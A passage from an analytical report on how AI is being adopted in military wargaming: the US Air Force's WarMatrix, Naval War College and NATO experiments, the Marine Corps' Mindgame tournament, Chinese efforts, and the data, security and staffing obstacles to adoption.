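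The first version of WarMatrix took its combat results from AFSIM, which uses engineers' equations rather than AI. The Air Force could have adjudicated a game this way years ago if it had assigned enough analysts to prepare the inputs and read the outputs.

The Air Force credits AI with speeding up the analysis in GE 26. The first version could also interpret a commander's typed intentions, though the Air Force has not said how much the players relied on that feature. Its account does not mention a program commanding either side. People made the decisions, so GE 26 was a wargame under NATO's definition, and its findings are not evidence of how well an AI commander would fight.

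It is less clear how people and software divide the work of adjudication. Lawhead said in January that WarMatrix could adjudicate "instead of humans", but the account of GE 26 says that human judgement remained central to adjudication. Both can be correct. According to the slides, AFSIM settled every "engagement", which normally means a fight between forces. Officers would still have to rule on everything else, such as an ally's reaction.

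Officers adjudicating a wargame might give different results for the same attack on different days. Physics-based adjudication fixes that problem, but it does not fix bad data. Figures for a Chinese missile that no American has tested must rest partly on intelligence estimates, and a wrong range would affect every engagement involving the missile.

### How much time does it save?

According to the U.S. Air Force slides, more than 150 users demonstrated a 70 to 80 per cent cut in the time needed to develop wargames and operation plans. The slides give the length of the older process as 12 to 18 months. If the cut applies to that whole period, developing a new game would take about two and a half to five and a half months.

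Lawhead put the older process at six months to a year. The same cut would reduce that to between about five weeks and three and a half months. The slides' figure of 12 to 18 months may include stages that Lawhead left out, since it is the time to "execute" a wargame, while the percentage refers to "development". Without a common starting point, it is unclear how many months the Air Force has saved.

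The origin of the percentage is also uncertain, though it probably comes from GE 26, because the number of users matches the attendance there. But players who spent two weeks in Alexandria could not have seen preparation time fall from a year to three months. They may have timed particular tasks, or estimated the saving from experience. A good test would have two teams prepare the same game, one with WarMatrix and one without, and would count the hours spent checking the software's work.

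Even a time saving well below the advertised one would be useful. A team that spends nine months on each game, one at a time, finishes four in three years. Cutting the time by a third would let it finish six. A sponsor might then get an answer in time for a budget decision due in the spring.

At the end of 2025, the Air Force was also looking for simulation technology that could run 10,000 times faster than real time, according to C4ISRNET. At that speed, a day of war takes less than nine seconds, and a single computer could simulate a six-day war a thousand times in about 14 hours. That would replace the "Monte Carlo of one" with a spread of outcomes.

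But GE 26 took two weeks to play about a week of war, because people need time to read reports, argue and write orders, and a faster simulator cannot shorten that time. The thousand runs are possible only if the players' orders stay fixed or a program makes the decisions.

### The $80 million agreement and the plan to 2032

In August 2026 the Pentagon awarded Code Metal, a Boston software company, $80 million for WarMatrix. *Code Metal lands $80 million Pentagon deal to modernize military wargaming* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company had earlier secured $17 million for the first usable version, and that the whole process took less than a year. The $80 million is eight times what the Wargaming Incentive Fund receives in a year. It leaves little doubt that the Pentagon is serious about WarMatrix, although JSIMS failed despite its funding.

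Code Metal's main product uses AI to translate software from one programming language to another, then checks that the new version works. Its chief executive, Peter Morales, told Fore that the company was "not replacing decades of validated code" but making it accessible to military users and to AI. This use of AI is outside the game itself. An old simulation that only a few specialists can run becomes more useful if software can rewrite it for modern computers and connect it to other tools.

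Code Metal says its technology can prove mathematically that a model behaves the same after translation as before, according to a company statement reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *Code Metal secures DoW contract*. Such a proof would rule out new errors in the translation, which is valuable when a model has taken decades to test. But the translated model would also keep every error in the original, so if the original overstates a missile's accuracy, the translated version will overstate it by the same amount.

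The Pentagon's trust in these models might not extend to their new uses either. Even with a perfect translation, COA Gen could exploit flaws in AFSIM that a staff comparing three plans would never encounter. The company says planners will develop courses of action "in hours rather than months", and Fore reports that analyses would take days, but both figures are the company's expectations.

The Air Force's plan runs from the first version in fiscal year 2026 to version 7 in 2032. The slides schedule the first software release for winter 2026 and the second for spring 2027, with wider use on classified networks in 2027 and 2028. Lines of development include logistics, space, land forces, amphibious landings, surface ships and submarines. If those are still to come, the version that informed the Air Force's leaders in March probably covered air combat much better than the rest of a Pacific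 war. Another line of development, "User vs AI", would let a person play against a program.

Several other organisations may join. In January, Lawhead said the Space Force and the Marine Corps were interested. The slides also list a "community of interest", not all of them necessarily users, that includes US commands in the Pacific and the Middle East, the Australian air force, OpenAI and Nvidia. When the Air Force prepared the slides, the Pentagon's cost assessment office had not yet decided about a next-generation wargame.

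JWARS, the Pentagon's earlier common campaign model, lost out to models that the services already owned. WarMatrix has a better chance of avoiding this because it connects to existing models, so the services can keep theirs. They would still have to agree on shared data and on whose model to trust when two give different results.

### Plans for the red side

By late November 2026, eight months after GE 26, the Air Force was using AI tools to explore concepts and courses of action for blue, according to *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026). Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's office for studies and analysis, told the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies on 30 November that the tools would work equally well for red. "We definitely plan to apply them to both," he said of the two sides in the service's wargames.

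Applying them to red would still leave out the fog of war, meaning commanders' uncertainty about what is happening. Niewood said this "is not something we really know how to incorporate" even for blue. AFSIM cannot calculate what a tired staff will believe when two reports contradict each other. Niewood said that "maybe" AI could help by supplying "personas of commanders and operators".

A persona of a Chinese commander would be especially hard to check, because China has not fought a major war recently and the Air Force has little recent behaviour to compare it with. Niewood acknowledged that adversaries may think differently from Americans and said the service was working with intelligence agencies on the problem. An intelligence analyst could review the persona's decisions, but would be guessing about many of the same things as the officer who plays red now.

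The Air Force had much larger ambitions a year earlier. In November 2025 it asked industry for AI agents that would represent "every entity" in a game and react on their own. The agents would play against one another, against people or alongside people. Twelve months later Niewood was still describing plans, which critics can cite as evidence of slow adoption. But the $80 million agreement was less than four months old by then, and putting thousands of untested agents into a game for the service's leaders would have been reckless.

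### The Naval War College's Global 21

The US Naval War College used simulation and AI in an even larger game, Global 21, which it ran in 2026 for the commander of the US Pacific Fleet. More than 700 people took part over nine days of 20 hours each. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk of the college, describes the game and the difficulties.

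A set of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard helped the adjudicators work out when forces would find and track some of the surface ships. Separately, analysts uploaded data from the game into MAGE, the language-model system that also forms part of WarMatrix, to look for findings on the game's research questions. The Air Force Wargaming Institute had developed MAGE. The analysts kept MAGE's findings apart from their own and compared the two sets afterwards. This was sensible, because an analyst who sees the machine's list first may stop looking for anything else.

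The comparison was an experiment within a game that had a real sponsor. Virtual Wizard belongs on the fourth level of uptake because the game depended on its results, but it is a simulation. MAGE belongs on the third level in this game because the college was testing its findings against the analysts'.

Compton and colleagues report that AI tools can struggle to recognise the importance of a single decision, combine information from different sources, and separate major developments from noise. In the river crossing, red's order to blow the bridge might be one line among hundreds in the log. A summary could omit it and still read well and be accurate about everything else. Picking out the decisions that matter is harder than typing up notes, which practitioners say language models now do well.

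The simulation, Virtual Wizard, also complicated the timing of the game. In a traditional game, adjudicators work out the results between turns, usually overnight. Virtual Wizard required people to make decisions while it was running, so the college assigned a few players as watch officers to make tactical choices for their side. As simulations become more detailed, they may need to run almost continuously. Designers might then set the length of a turn to suit the computer, when it should depend on how long the players need to think.

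Both kinds of tool required more computers, specialists, staff and space. This does not necessarily contradict the Air Force's claim of large savings, because the two services measured different things. WarMatrix may shorten the preparation for a game, while Global 21 needed more people during the game. A full account of the savings would have to include both effects.

On 29 and 30 September 2026, the college also held what it called the first conference on AI in analytical wargaming (U.S. Naval War College, 2026). That is late for a field that has discussed the subject since the 1980s. The conference is a sign of professional interest, but little evidence of how many people use the tools. Two officers studying at the college, Majors Jones and Sanko, had meanwhile built an AI tool to show commanders their possible moves and the enemy's replies. The college quotes its president praising the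 project, but this is an endorsement of the students' work, not a test of the tool.

### NATO's test of a language model

On 28 November 2025 the NATO Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, held its first wargame experiment with AI, called Frontlines of Rasputitsa. The centre wanted to know whether language models could explain and apply rules, help players, run a side alone and write scenarios. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports what happened in each of the experiment's three phases.

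In the first phase, AI played a complete game without people. It told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. In a hypothetical case, a model might describe a tank advance vividly and plausibly but move the tanks twice as far as the rules allow. A reader of the story might miss the error, and every later turn would start from the wrong position.

In the second phase, people played with the model's help. The model was good at teaching but less accurate in execution. The organisers then rewrote the rules in structured formats, with a fixed place for each piece of information, and ran the game again. This time the model followed the rules much better and gave clearer rulings.

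That improvement came from better preparation, which is good news for staffs that cannot build their own models. The result agrees with Epstein's test of AI umpires, in which a written rule improved consistency more than the choice of model did. However, the centre's account gives no error rates, and the people running the third phase had also gained practice in the second. Models have improved since November 2025, so the failures of the first phase may now be rarer. The experiment informed no military plan, but it supports using a language model as an assistant with someone checking its moves.

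Johns Hopkins APL's GenWar is at a similar stage but closer to use on real problems. NextGen Defense reports that the laboratory is adapting GenWar and a related system, the Strategic AI Gaming Engine, to run on classified networks with sensitive data about US adversaries.

### The Mindgame tournament

In October 2026 the US Marine Corps invited service members, government civilians and contractors to compete against an AI opponent built by the company Strategy Robot. The Mindgame tournament runs from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so it has no results yet. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reports that people play online in Command Professional Edition, a commercial wargame, and that the games involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups.

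The Marine Corps says the tournament's AI opponent uses game theory to generate courses of action and changes its strategy as the game unfolds, rather than following a script. The tournament also tests a language model as a coach. After each game, players can question it about their own decisions and ask how to improve.

Mindgame could supply evidence that Black's research at the Naval Postgraduate School lacked, because Black's programs fought mainly against one short script. Human players will look for weaknesses in their opponent and will have four months to find some. The results will be more informative if the Marine Corps publishes them by scenario and date. If an opponent wins every game in December but loses most of them in March, people have learned to exploit a weakness in it.

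Even if the AI did well, the Air Force's problem with red would remain, because an AI could beat every Marine in the tournament without fighting as a Chinese admiral would. The players are also volunteers competing for prizes, so they may be better at computer wargames than the average officer. The Marine Corps describes the event as a step towards bringing AI into wargaming, a description that fits the third level of uptake.

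### Is China ahead?

Black and Darken wrote in 2024 that America's adversaries, mainly meaning China, had "swiftly grasped" the chance to modernise their wargames while the Pentagon moved slowly. As evidence, they cited AlphaWar, an AI wargaming system inspired by DeepMind's StarCraft program; Mozi, a platform for campaign and tactical games that can also train AI agents; and national competitions for AI players. They were arguing for more American spending on their own field, but the systems they named are real.

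China's army has little recent experience of combat, so its officers must learn about command in some other way. This gives it a strong reason to be interested in AI wargaming. The Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting* traces Chinese military use of expert systems, which are programs built from written rules, to the late 1980s and 1990s, when RAND was developing Sam and Ivan.

China's staff colleges and regional headquarters at first built their own computer wargaming centres, and their games had little in common, much like the separate service models that JSIMS and JWARS were meant to replace. War on the Rocks' *The People’s Liberation Army on Wargaming* calls the result "wasteful and uncoordinated". In 1997 the Central Military Commission, which controls China's armed forces, reportedly moved Hu Xiaofeng to the National Defense University to take charge of computer wargaming.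 Black and Darken add that senior officers distrusted the first tools and found them clunky, and that the army made a fresh start in 2007.

The evidence is best for use in education. The Institute for the Study of War's *Learning Warfare from the Laboratory* reports that the army has expanded wargaming in its officers' courses, particularly at the National Defense University, and has developed new systems with technology companies. Thousands of military and civilian students take part in annual competitions. Janes says these competitions serve several purposes, including educating the public about defence, training officers and experimenting with AI.

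The two countries also use similar wargaming software. Mozi's designers imitated Command: Modern Air Naval Operations, a commercial game that the United States and many of its allies use. Mindgame runs on the professional edition of the same series.

Chinese military AI competitions are easy to document, but counting them can mislead because many are not directly relevant to wargaming. The Diplomat's *The PLA's AI Competitions* (2020) describes one that was, a contest hosted by the Central Military Commission's equipment department to design the best algorithms for joint operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a 2023 contest that tested defences against drone swarms, and another, on electronic and underwater targeting, that drew more than 100 teams. Success at tasks such as locating a submarine by sound does not show that a team can plan a campaign.

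Claims about China's most advanced systems depend more on inference. Defense One (2025), citing a Taiwanese defence institute, describes War Skull, a wargaming system that can change its strategy to suit different opponents and whose second generation dates from 2020. The report says it is uncertain whether the system would be useful in real combat. *淺談中共兵棋推演變革* (2026), an article in Taiwan's navy journal about changes in Chinese wargaming, warns that Battle Skull, apparently the same system in another translation, and a second system called Prophet can drastically shorten the time China needs to make decisions. A Taiwanese officer has good reason to prepare for the worst case, so the warning does not establish that the systems work as feared.

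Researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defense University gave an AI "virtual commander" supreme command in large computer wargames that involved every branch of the armed forces. They designed it to imitate the experience, thinking and personality of human commanders, including their flaws. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* reports the experiment from a 2024 Chinese paper.

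This goes further than anything the US Air Force described at GE 26, where people gave the orders, but it is also much less ready for use, since the program was confined to a laboratory. Two years later, Niewood suggested something similar, using personas of commanders. If the Chinese researchers could show that their program makes the same mistakes as a particular general, they would have solved a problem that American wargamers still have, but giving the program a plausible personality is not enough to show that.

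### What Chinese researchers say about their own obstacles

Chinese authors describe many of the same difficulties as American and British ones. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*, compare wargames with Go, poker and StarCraft, and note that in wargames the two sides are unequal, chance plays a larger part and decisions carry high risks. They also analyse the limits of current methods, so Chinese specialists evidently did not consider the problem solved.

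The broadest recent review, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), found similar doubts throughout the army. It covered more than 100 articles from 16 journals linked to the Chinese army, published between January 2024 and July 2025. It found many reports of AI in education and simulation-based training, but only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up command decisions, and no evidence of concrete applications.

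Chinese researchers complained of a shortage of real data, for example about complex air combat. They proposed collecting more from varied operations and filling the gaps with synthetic, or computer-generated, data. Such data could help train a program, but it reflects the assumptions of whoever wrote the simulation. The researchers also worried that language models invent facts, and that officers might overlook options the AI had not offered.

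Another worry was that too few military decision-makers understand AI. The army already criticises its officers for the "five incapables", its term for weaknesses in judging a situation, understanding their superiors' intentions, making their own operational decisions, deploying forces and handling the unexpected. Wargames are a natural way to practise these skills, which helps explain the army's investment. An AI adviser could make these weaknesses worse if officers used it to avoid deciding for themselves. Wang and colleagues think the army may use advanced AI to compensate for its commanders' shortcomings, and recommend that outside analysts watch for this.

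They acknowledge that their method has limits. Articles in academic journals may not reflect what units do, and a secret planning staff would not publish its results, so the lack of published applications is weak evidence that there are none. Secrecy can also hide failures, so it is no reason to assume that China's unpublished systems are better than its published ones.

China moved early to put computer wargames and AI contests into military education, and in that sense the claim that it is ahead is reasonable. It is unproven that Chinese staffs plan wars with better AI. No public Chinese source describes a game comparable to GE 26, with a known date, known participants and findings for the head of a service. Black and Darken wrote before WarMatrix was usable, so their judgement that the Pentagon had made little progress is less accurate for the US Air Force now than it was in 2024.

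### Cases by level of uptake

The levels below apply to the AI in each case, not to any simulation it worked with. WarMatrix appears twice because its parts are at different levels.

| Case | What the AI does or would do | Level at the end of 2026 | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ender's Foundry, United States | Find new tactics in simulation | Announced | DARPA has invited bids for related research |
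| WarMatrix, AI on the red side | Explore red's options or play against a person | Funded | Niewood still described this as a plan |
| GenWar, United States | Translate orders for AFSIM, advise players and play enemy leaders | Tried in an experiment | Its developers are adapting it for classified networks |
| Frontlines of Rasputitsa, NATO | Explain rules, adjudicate, write scenarios and run a side | Tried in an experiment | Made critical errors when it played alone |
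| MAGE in Global 21, US Navy | Look for findings in the game's data | Tried in an experiment | Analysts kept its findings separate from their own |
| Student tool, US Naval War College | Show possible moves and countermoves | Tried in an experiment | Known mainly from the college's own praise |
| Mindgame, US Marine Corps | Play against people and help them review their decisions | Tried in an experiment | Ends in April 2027, with no results yet |
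| AI agents in Chinese competitions | Play joint operations against people or other programs | Tried in an experiment | Many of the contests test other military skills |
| Virtual commander, China | Command all branches in computer games | Tried in an experiment | Confined to a laboratory |
| War Skull, China | Adapt its strategy to different opponents | Unclear | No public evidence that it has informed a decision |
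| WarMatrix in GE 26, US Air Force | Speed up analysis | Used in a game that informs decisions | AFSIM calculated the combat results, and people commanded both sides |

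## Why do wargames leave so little data for a machine to use?

When the Naval War College tried an AI system on Global 21, its analysts had streams of data from the game to upload, but many wargames leave little more than a report. A program that learns from past games needs records of what each player saw, what they decided and why, and few staffs keep all three. The records they do keep are in separate systems, and many are secret. These gaps and restrictions seriously hinder some uses of AI but hardly affect others.

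### From the table to the archive

Suppose on the first morning of the river crossing, blue's officers argue for forty minutes. One points out that the brigade has no bridging equipment nearby. The commander replies that red will never blow up its only bridge, and moves three cardboard markers to the river.

The markers now show what blue decided, but not that anyone raised the problem of the bridge. On the next turn somebody moves them again, and the old position is lost unless an analyst has photographed it or written it down. Before a program could use the photograph, a person would have to enter which unit each marker represented and how much of the map each side could see. An analyst taking notes by hand will probably record the commander's order but may miss the objection.

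If two rooms of players each talk for six hours a day over three days, at about 150 words a minute, they speak about 324,000 words. A 10,000-word report is about 3 per cent as long. The sponsor would have no use for most of the rest, so the report writer has good reason to leave out the options that officers rejected. But anyone who wants to teach a program how officers decide needs those options.

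Delays in writing up a game lose even more information. Turn Zero describes staff typing up whiteboards and turning piles of notes into a report weeks after everyone has moved on. By then, nobody may remember why a player crossed out a particular route.

Language models could now save much of what is said in a game. ITEC's *Applying artificial intelligence techniques to improve wargaming design and delivery* (2025), a talk by two simulation specialists at a defence training conference, proposed using them to summarise discussions as they happen and pick out the main decisions. It also proposed an archive of past games for AI tools to search. But even a perfect transcript wouldn't show where a player was pointing when they said "Send them over there". According to Turn Zero, a person is also still needed to keep a game's awkward moments in the record.

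Some of the loss is deliberate. Cohen notes that organisers have to keep reminding players to be discreet, and refers to the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. A colonel might admit to doubting the plan only on that condition. Removing the names protects the colonel, but then a program cannot be used to check whether the officer who doubted the plan later ordered the attack. Labels such as "blue 3" would preserve the connection, but in a team of six, colleagues could easily guess who blue 3 was.

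Cohen says that the best designers generally treat a game as a very expensive, one-time research project. Once the sponsor has an answer, a searchable record of every turn is of little further use to them. It would mainly help analysts in other offices, years later.

Playing on a computer solves part of the problem. WarMatrix logs events as they happen, and the Virtual Wizard simulation tools stored data from Global 21 for later analysis. Such a log can show that two fighters took off at 06:10 and fired at 06:32, but somebody has to ask to find out how close the player came to keeping them on the ground.

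### What GAO found in the archives

Archives usually receive a document about the game. When GAO examined the Pentagon's wargame data in 2023, its examples of that data included final reports, data on each side's forces and the names of people to contact, but not a record of each move or of what the players said.

Even the reports were hard to find. Most organisations do not have to put their games in the Wargaming Repository, the Pentagon's central database. Officials who did not use it told GAO that it was difficult to navigate, had no consistent standard for entries and was of little value because so few others took part. It also holds nothing classified above secret. Several of the services' own wargaming officials did not know it existed, and others wrongly believed it was no longer maintained. Some officials found it valuable for discovering earlier analysis and meeting other wargamers.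 GAO does not say how many officials found it valuable or how many avoided it.

Other archives had developed alongside the Repository. The Joint Staff set up the Joint Experimentation Network in 2020 for data from all kinds of experiments, including wargames. The Army had a system called Forge, the Navy was building its own, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, kept a separate classified collection. The Army and Navy had begun connecting their systems to the joint network but had not finished. Soon after the network opened, staff copied relevant parts of the Repository into it, but they had not done so regularly since.

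Officials told GAO that separate systems are not necessarily a problem. The Navy may want to record details about ships that the Army does not need. But the systems had no agreed way to exchange data regularly. GAO found that some results were not recorded, or were not shared outside the organisation that produced them, and that officials could not effectively compare games about the same scenario or adversary.

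Suppose three headquarters have each played the river crossing. One reports the share of vehicles lost, another says that blue "took the town with heavy losses", and the third lists lessons but gives no result. An analyst cannot combine these into an estimate of whether the plan works. A common format would fix that, but the games might still have used different rules. If one umpire let infantry wade across and another did not, the analyst would need to know that before comparing the results.

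Proposals to fix this keep appearing. A June 2026 article in War on the Rocks proposes that the services plan their games within an annual framework, analyse them by a standard method and feed the results into a larger series. GAO's recommendation for a shared approach to wargame data is still open. The services have similar trouble outside wargaming. In 2025 GAO told the Pentagon to deal with the main obstacles to connecting the services' command systems, which also depends on sharing data.

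In 2022 the Marine Corps ordered its Warfighting Laboratory to publish unclassified summaries of its main games on Force Design 2030. It also planned to release an unclassified version of every service-level report within 90 days of the game. A language model could read such reports immediately, though they would contain few of the players' individual decisions.

### A German specialist's explanation

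The German armed forces have a similar problem with maps and markers. For *Where the army does not use AI*, a newsletter article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril interviewed Jan Landsiedel, a wargaming specialist at the Bundeswehr Office for Defence Planning. Landsiedel said that AI plays a very small role in wargames. The article is undated but mentions ChatGPT, so the interview took place after November 2022 and may not describe German practice at the end of 2026.

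The article gives two main reasons but does not make clear whether each is Landsiedel's or Kayser-Bril's. One is that AI is poor at simulating politics. The article cites a 2020 university study and adds that later language models were not much better at open-ended games. That judgement may be out of date, since the models in Payne's 2026 nuclear games could play national leaders through a whole crisis, though not necessarily realistically.

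The other reason is that most games are not digital. Each one answers a different question, so each would need its own expensive digital version. If that version takes 30 working days to build and a staff plays it once, the data from that one game take 30 days of work. Playing it thirty times would reduce this to one day per game.

Software is making this cheaper. *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?* (Chretien, 2026) describes using AI-assisted coding to run a board game about military logistics a thousand times. Chretien had designed the game and, as a retired US Army simulation officer, knew more about modelling than most wargamers, but one designer can now do work that would once have required a software contract.

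Landsiedel mentioned some small uses of AI, such as controlling individual units on a virtual battlefield and analysing reports from a game. Both are possible without an archive of past moves. Landsiedel said that players enjoy the games and take them seriously, so they do not secretly consult ChatGPT while playing. Most settings ban smartphones anyway, because the games use secret information. The ban also rules out the easiest way to record what players say.

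### Thirty years of British shots and hits

Britain has kept much better records of its live training. Professional Wargaming's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities and Risks for Defence & Wargaming*, a 2025 set of slides by Tom Mouat, describes the Tactical Engagement System, which tracks soldiers and vehicles as they fight mock battles. The Ministry of Defence paid to keep all the data from the part made by the Swedish company Saab. The data cover about thirty years and include where people were, which way they faced, how they moved, when they fired, what they hit and the weather.

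The slides do not name anyone who has used the archive for machine learning, though it looks ideal for that purpose. After describing the archive, Mouat warns that an AI system does not detect when its data are bad.

Even a very detailed record can mislead. Training systems like this one use lasers in place of bullets, and a leafy bush can block a laser but not a bullet. The log might therefore show a soldier surviving behind a bush when real fire would have been fatal, and a program trained on thousands of such fights could learn that bushes are excellent cover. The older records also date from before small drones were common, so a program trained on them would learn to hide from the wrong threats.

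With those errors corrected, the archive could help analysts check how quickly infantry move under fire or how often a tank crew hits its target in training. It would be much less useful for testing how commanders plan, because none of the items Mouat lists shows what a commander was trying to do. Britain could collect so much because sensors were already measuring every shot, but no sensor captures people's arguments around a map in the same way.

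### Secret rooms and secret networks

American wargames usually take place in secure rooms because they are classified, and security officials decide what equipment can go in. The records stay on a network approved for their level of secrecy. An AI model can work on them only if it runs on that network, so analysts of a secret game may be unable to use the best model available to the public.

The Pentagon's largest AI programme does not solve this problem. In August 2026, after months of security testing, it added ChatGPT to the tools approved for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Grok was added the same day, joining Google's Gemini on the GenAI.mil portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). About three million people now have access to the portal, and almost 1.7 million had used it by July (Kelley,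 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). An officer can use the portal to draft an invented scenario, but approval for unclassified work does not cover the transcript of a secret game.

Staff can install models on closed networks. Compton and colleagues report that the Naval War College ran several language models on its own gaming network during Global 21. WarMatrix and GenWar are due to move onto classified networks too. Each installation needs its own security checks, and if every update has to pass them, the installed model may lag behind the public version.

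A model trained on secret games might repeat what it learned, so officials would have to treat the model itself as secret. Pooling the records also increases the damage from a leak, because a spy who stole a complete archive could see which American plans fail most often and why. That risk is a good reason to keep some records apart, but it does not explain the lack of a common format. Organisations could describe their games in the same way, keep the files on their own networks and let approved analysts search them.

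Secrecy affects the quality of the records too. The Repository holds nothing above secret, so it leaves out games involving the most sensitive weapons. Research centres and contractors that run games for the Pentagon sometimes cannot get the classified data they need. GAO heard of one research centre that did not know about certain underwater capabilities and so could not properly adjudicate the players' moves. A program trained on records of that game would also learn its faulty rulings.

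The Marine Corps has spent $79 million on a wargaming centre to relieve the shortage of secure rooms. General Robert Neller, then its commandant, ordered the "secure, centralized" centre in 2017, according to *Marine Wargaming Center, Allowing High-Tech Prep for War, Unveiled at Quantico* (2024). Construction began in May 2021, and the Corps dedicated the 100,000-square-foot building, now named after Neller, on 31 May 2024 (Marine Corps Times, 2024). That was about a year later than officials had told GAO to expect.

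Getting the centre into working order has taken longer. Marine Corps Systems Command's *2030 and Beyond* gave 2025 as the expected date for full capability. Halldale's *US Marine Corps Wargaming and Analysis Center Unveiled* gave the same year for initial capability only, and Shephard Media's *New rules* later put initial capability in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. There appears to be no public confirmation that the centre met that date. At the end of 2026 the building is open, but it is unclear how many highly classified games it can host.

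More rooms will allow more games but won't make their records easier to compare. Twenty games a year on twenty subjects would produce twenty unconnected reports. The centre's main advantage is that it can hold games at the highest levels of secrecy, but the Repository cannot store records of those games.

### Does a language model need old games?

A language model has already learned from much published military history and doctrine, and it can start playing once it has the rules. League and Dawson's AI players needed a description of a border dispute but no archive of earlier ones. Ataraxos mastered Stratego by playing against itself. On this view, staffs can generate as many games as they like and need not worry about lost notes.

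*Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn’t Ready*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the way offices collect data prevents them from training models or comparing games. The first problem matters less now because many uses no longer require a ministry to train a model from scratch, but games are still hard to compare.

Simulated games cannot fill every gap in the records, because each run repeats any mistake in the rules and AI players may not act as people would. The table separates the uses that can go ahead now from those that need better records.

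| Use of AI | What it needs | Does the lack of past records prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a scenario | The sponsor's question, maps and doctrine | No |
| Summarising a game in progress | A recording of that game | No, if security rules allow the recording |
| Running a game thousands of times | Coded rules and a program to choose the moves | No, but somebody has to check the rules against other evidence |
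| Finding earlier games on a subject | Reports from many organisations | Yes |
| Combining results from several games | Reports in a common format, with the rules each game used | Yes |
| Checking a model against human decisions | What people knew, what they could have done and what they chose | Yes, unless researchers run new games to find out |

### Checking a model against people

Suppose a staff wants to know whether a model playing red blows up a bridge about as often as human commanders do. The model can play ten thousand games, but the archive might hold only ten in which people faced the same choice. If they blew up the bridge in five of those, the true human rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent, so a model that did it 30 per cent of the time would pass the test, as would one that did it 70 per cent of the time.

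Narrowing that range to 10 percentage points either way would take about 96 games with human players. At its planned rate of 20 games a year, the Quantico centre would need almost five years to play that many, even if it ran only the river crossing.

Researchers can get answers faster by giving many people the same decision at once. Mouat describes a course on which 40 colonels and one-star officers planned a humanitarian mission to Somalia. Their solutions varied widely, which Mouat considered a strength. If 40 officers each decided separately whether to blow the bridge, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points after one afternoon. The staff could also see whether the model's choices varied as much as the officers' did. But a single decision on paper would test only part of a wargame, because no opponent reacts and the officers don't have to deal with the consequences later.

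The Marine Corps' Mindgame tournament could supply longer sequences of decisions. Its players enter their orders into a computer, so the organisers could record every order without anyone taking notes. The record would still lack the players' reasons unless the AI coach prompts players to explain their orders and the Corps saves the answers.

Even a complete archive of American games would not show how a Chinese commander decides, because American officers play the red, or adversary, side. A model trained on red's moves would learn how those officers think a Chinese commander would act. Officials also told GAO that they had trouble finding well-qualified people to play red.

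## How do staffing, incentives and procurement slow adoption?

Even with complete records, a wargaming office needs someone to learn the software, a sponsor who will accept its results, an official to approve it and money to keep it running. These depend on different people, some of whom have good reasons to refuse.

### Too many requests, too few staff

Naval War College officials told GAO for the 2023 audit that the college could meet only about 40 per cent of the demand for its wargames. Eight of the 11 combatant commands said they lacked the staff or other resources they needed, and some Pentagon offices had cut back or cancelled games. The other three commands, the Center for Army Analysis and the Joint Staff's gaming division said they had enough.

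Overloaded staff have good reason to want automation. To meet all its demand, the college would have to run two and a half times as many games, which its current staff could do only if each game took 60 per cent less of their time. The Air Force advertises a cut of 70 to 80 per cent in development time for WarMatrix, but development is only part of the work. If development takes half of the staff's hours, a 75 per cent cut would save 37.5 per cent of the total, and the college could then meet 64 per cent of demand.

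New software takes staff time before it saves any. Suppose a team of five runs ten games a year. If one of them spends six months learning and testing a new tool, the team runs nine. If the tool then saves a fifth of the work on each game, the team can run 12 or 13 games in every later year. The later gain outweighs the lost game, but the head of the team has to turn away a sponsor this year, perhaps a general, for a benefit that may arrive after the head has moved to another job. If the person who learned the tool moves too, the team has to train someone else.

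No service had standard qualifications for wargamers in 2023, so officials looked for people with related skills, including hobbyists, and often trained them on the job. Officials told GAO that this left staff less time for their main duties.

Contractors fill many of the gaps. They made up 15 of the 25 people in the Marine Corps' wargaming division, and US Indo-Pacific Command relied almost entirely on contractors and outside research centres to run its games. This can help new technology spread, because contractors often know more about software than the officers who hire them. Space Command told GAO that it depended on them for new information technology. However, the military may lose these skills when the contract ends. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the Pentagon does not track how much it depends on contractors. GAO found an example at US European Command, which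 did not record how much time each contractor spent on wargames.

A busy office can still experiment. Naval War College staff tried AI analysis during Global 21, which Compton and colleagues call the largest and most sophisticated game in the college's history. But the analysts also did their own analysis for comparison, so the trial added to their work.

U.S. Naval War College's *Navy Introduces Joint Warfighter Evaluation Pilot for Future Flag Officers* describes a new task for the college, a programme that will use wargames to help judge whether senior officers are fit for promotion to admiral. Moltke used wargames in much the same way, which made ambitious Prussian officers take them seriously. But unless the college gets more staff, these games will compete with analytic ones for the same people.

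Software cannot relieve every shortage of players. ARI opens its case for AI with an imagined Pentagon game in which substitutes play because the generals and undersecretaries are busy with meetings. An AI player would not solve that problem for a sponsor who wants to know what a particular general would decide, because it would be a substitute too. The Defense Science Board thought that games about long-term strategy needed serious participation by senior leaders.

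### What sponsors and providers stand to lose

Suppose the general who planned the river crossing has already promised it to a superior. A single wargame has a 44 per cent chance of producing a clean success that the general can report. A thousand simulated runs would almost certainly show that the plan fails more often than it works. A sponsor who wants to improve the plan would be glad to know this, but a general who only wants approval is better off with the single game.

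Officials and providers told GAO that any wargame can be biased, for example by a design that leads to a foregone conclusion. A provider inside the Pentagon may not want to embarrass its sponsor or contradict senior leaders, and a contractor may want the sponsor's next contract.

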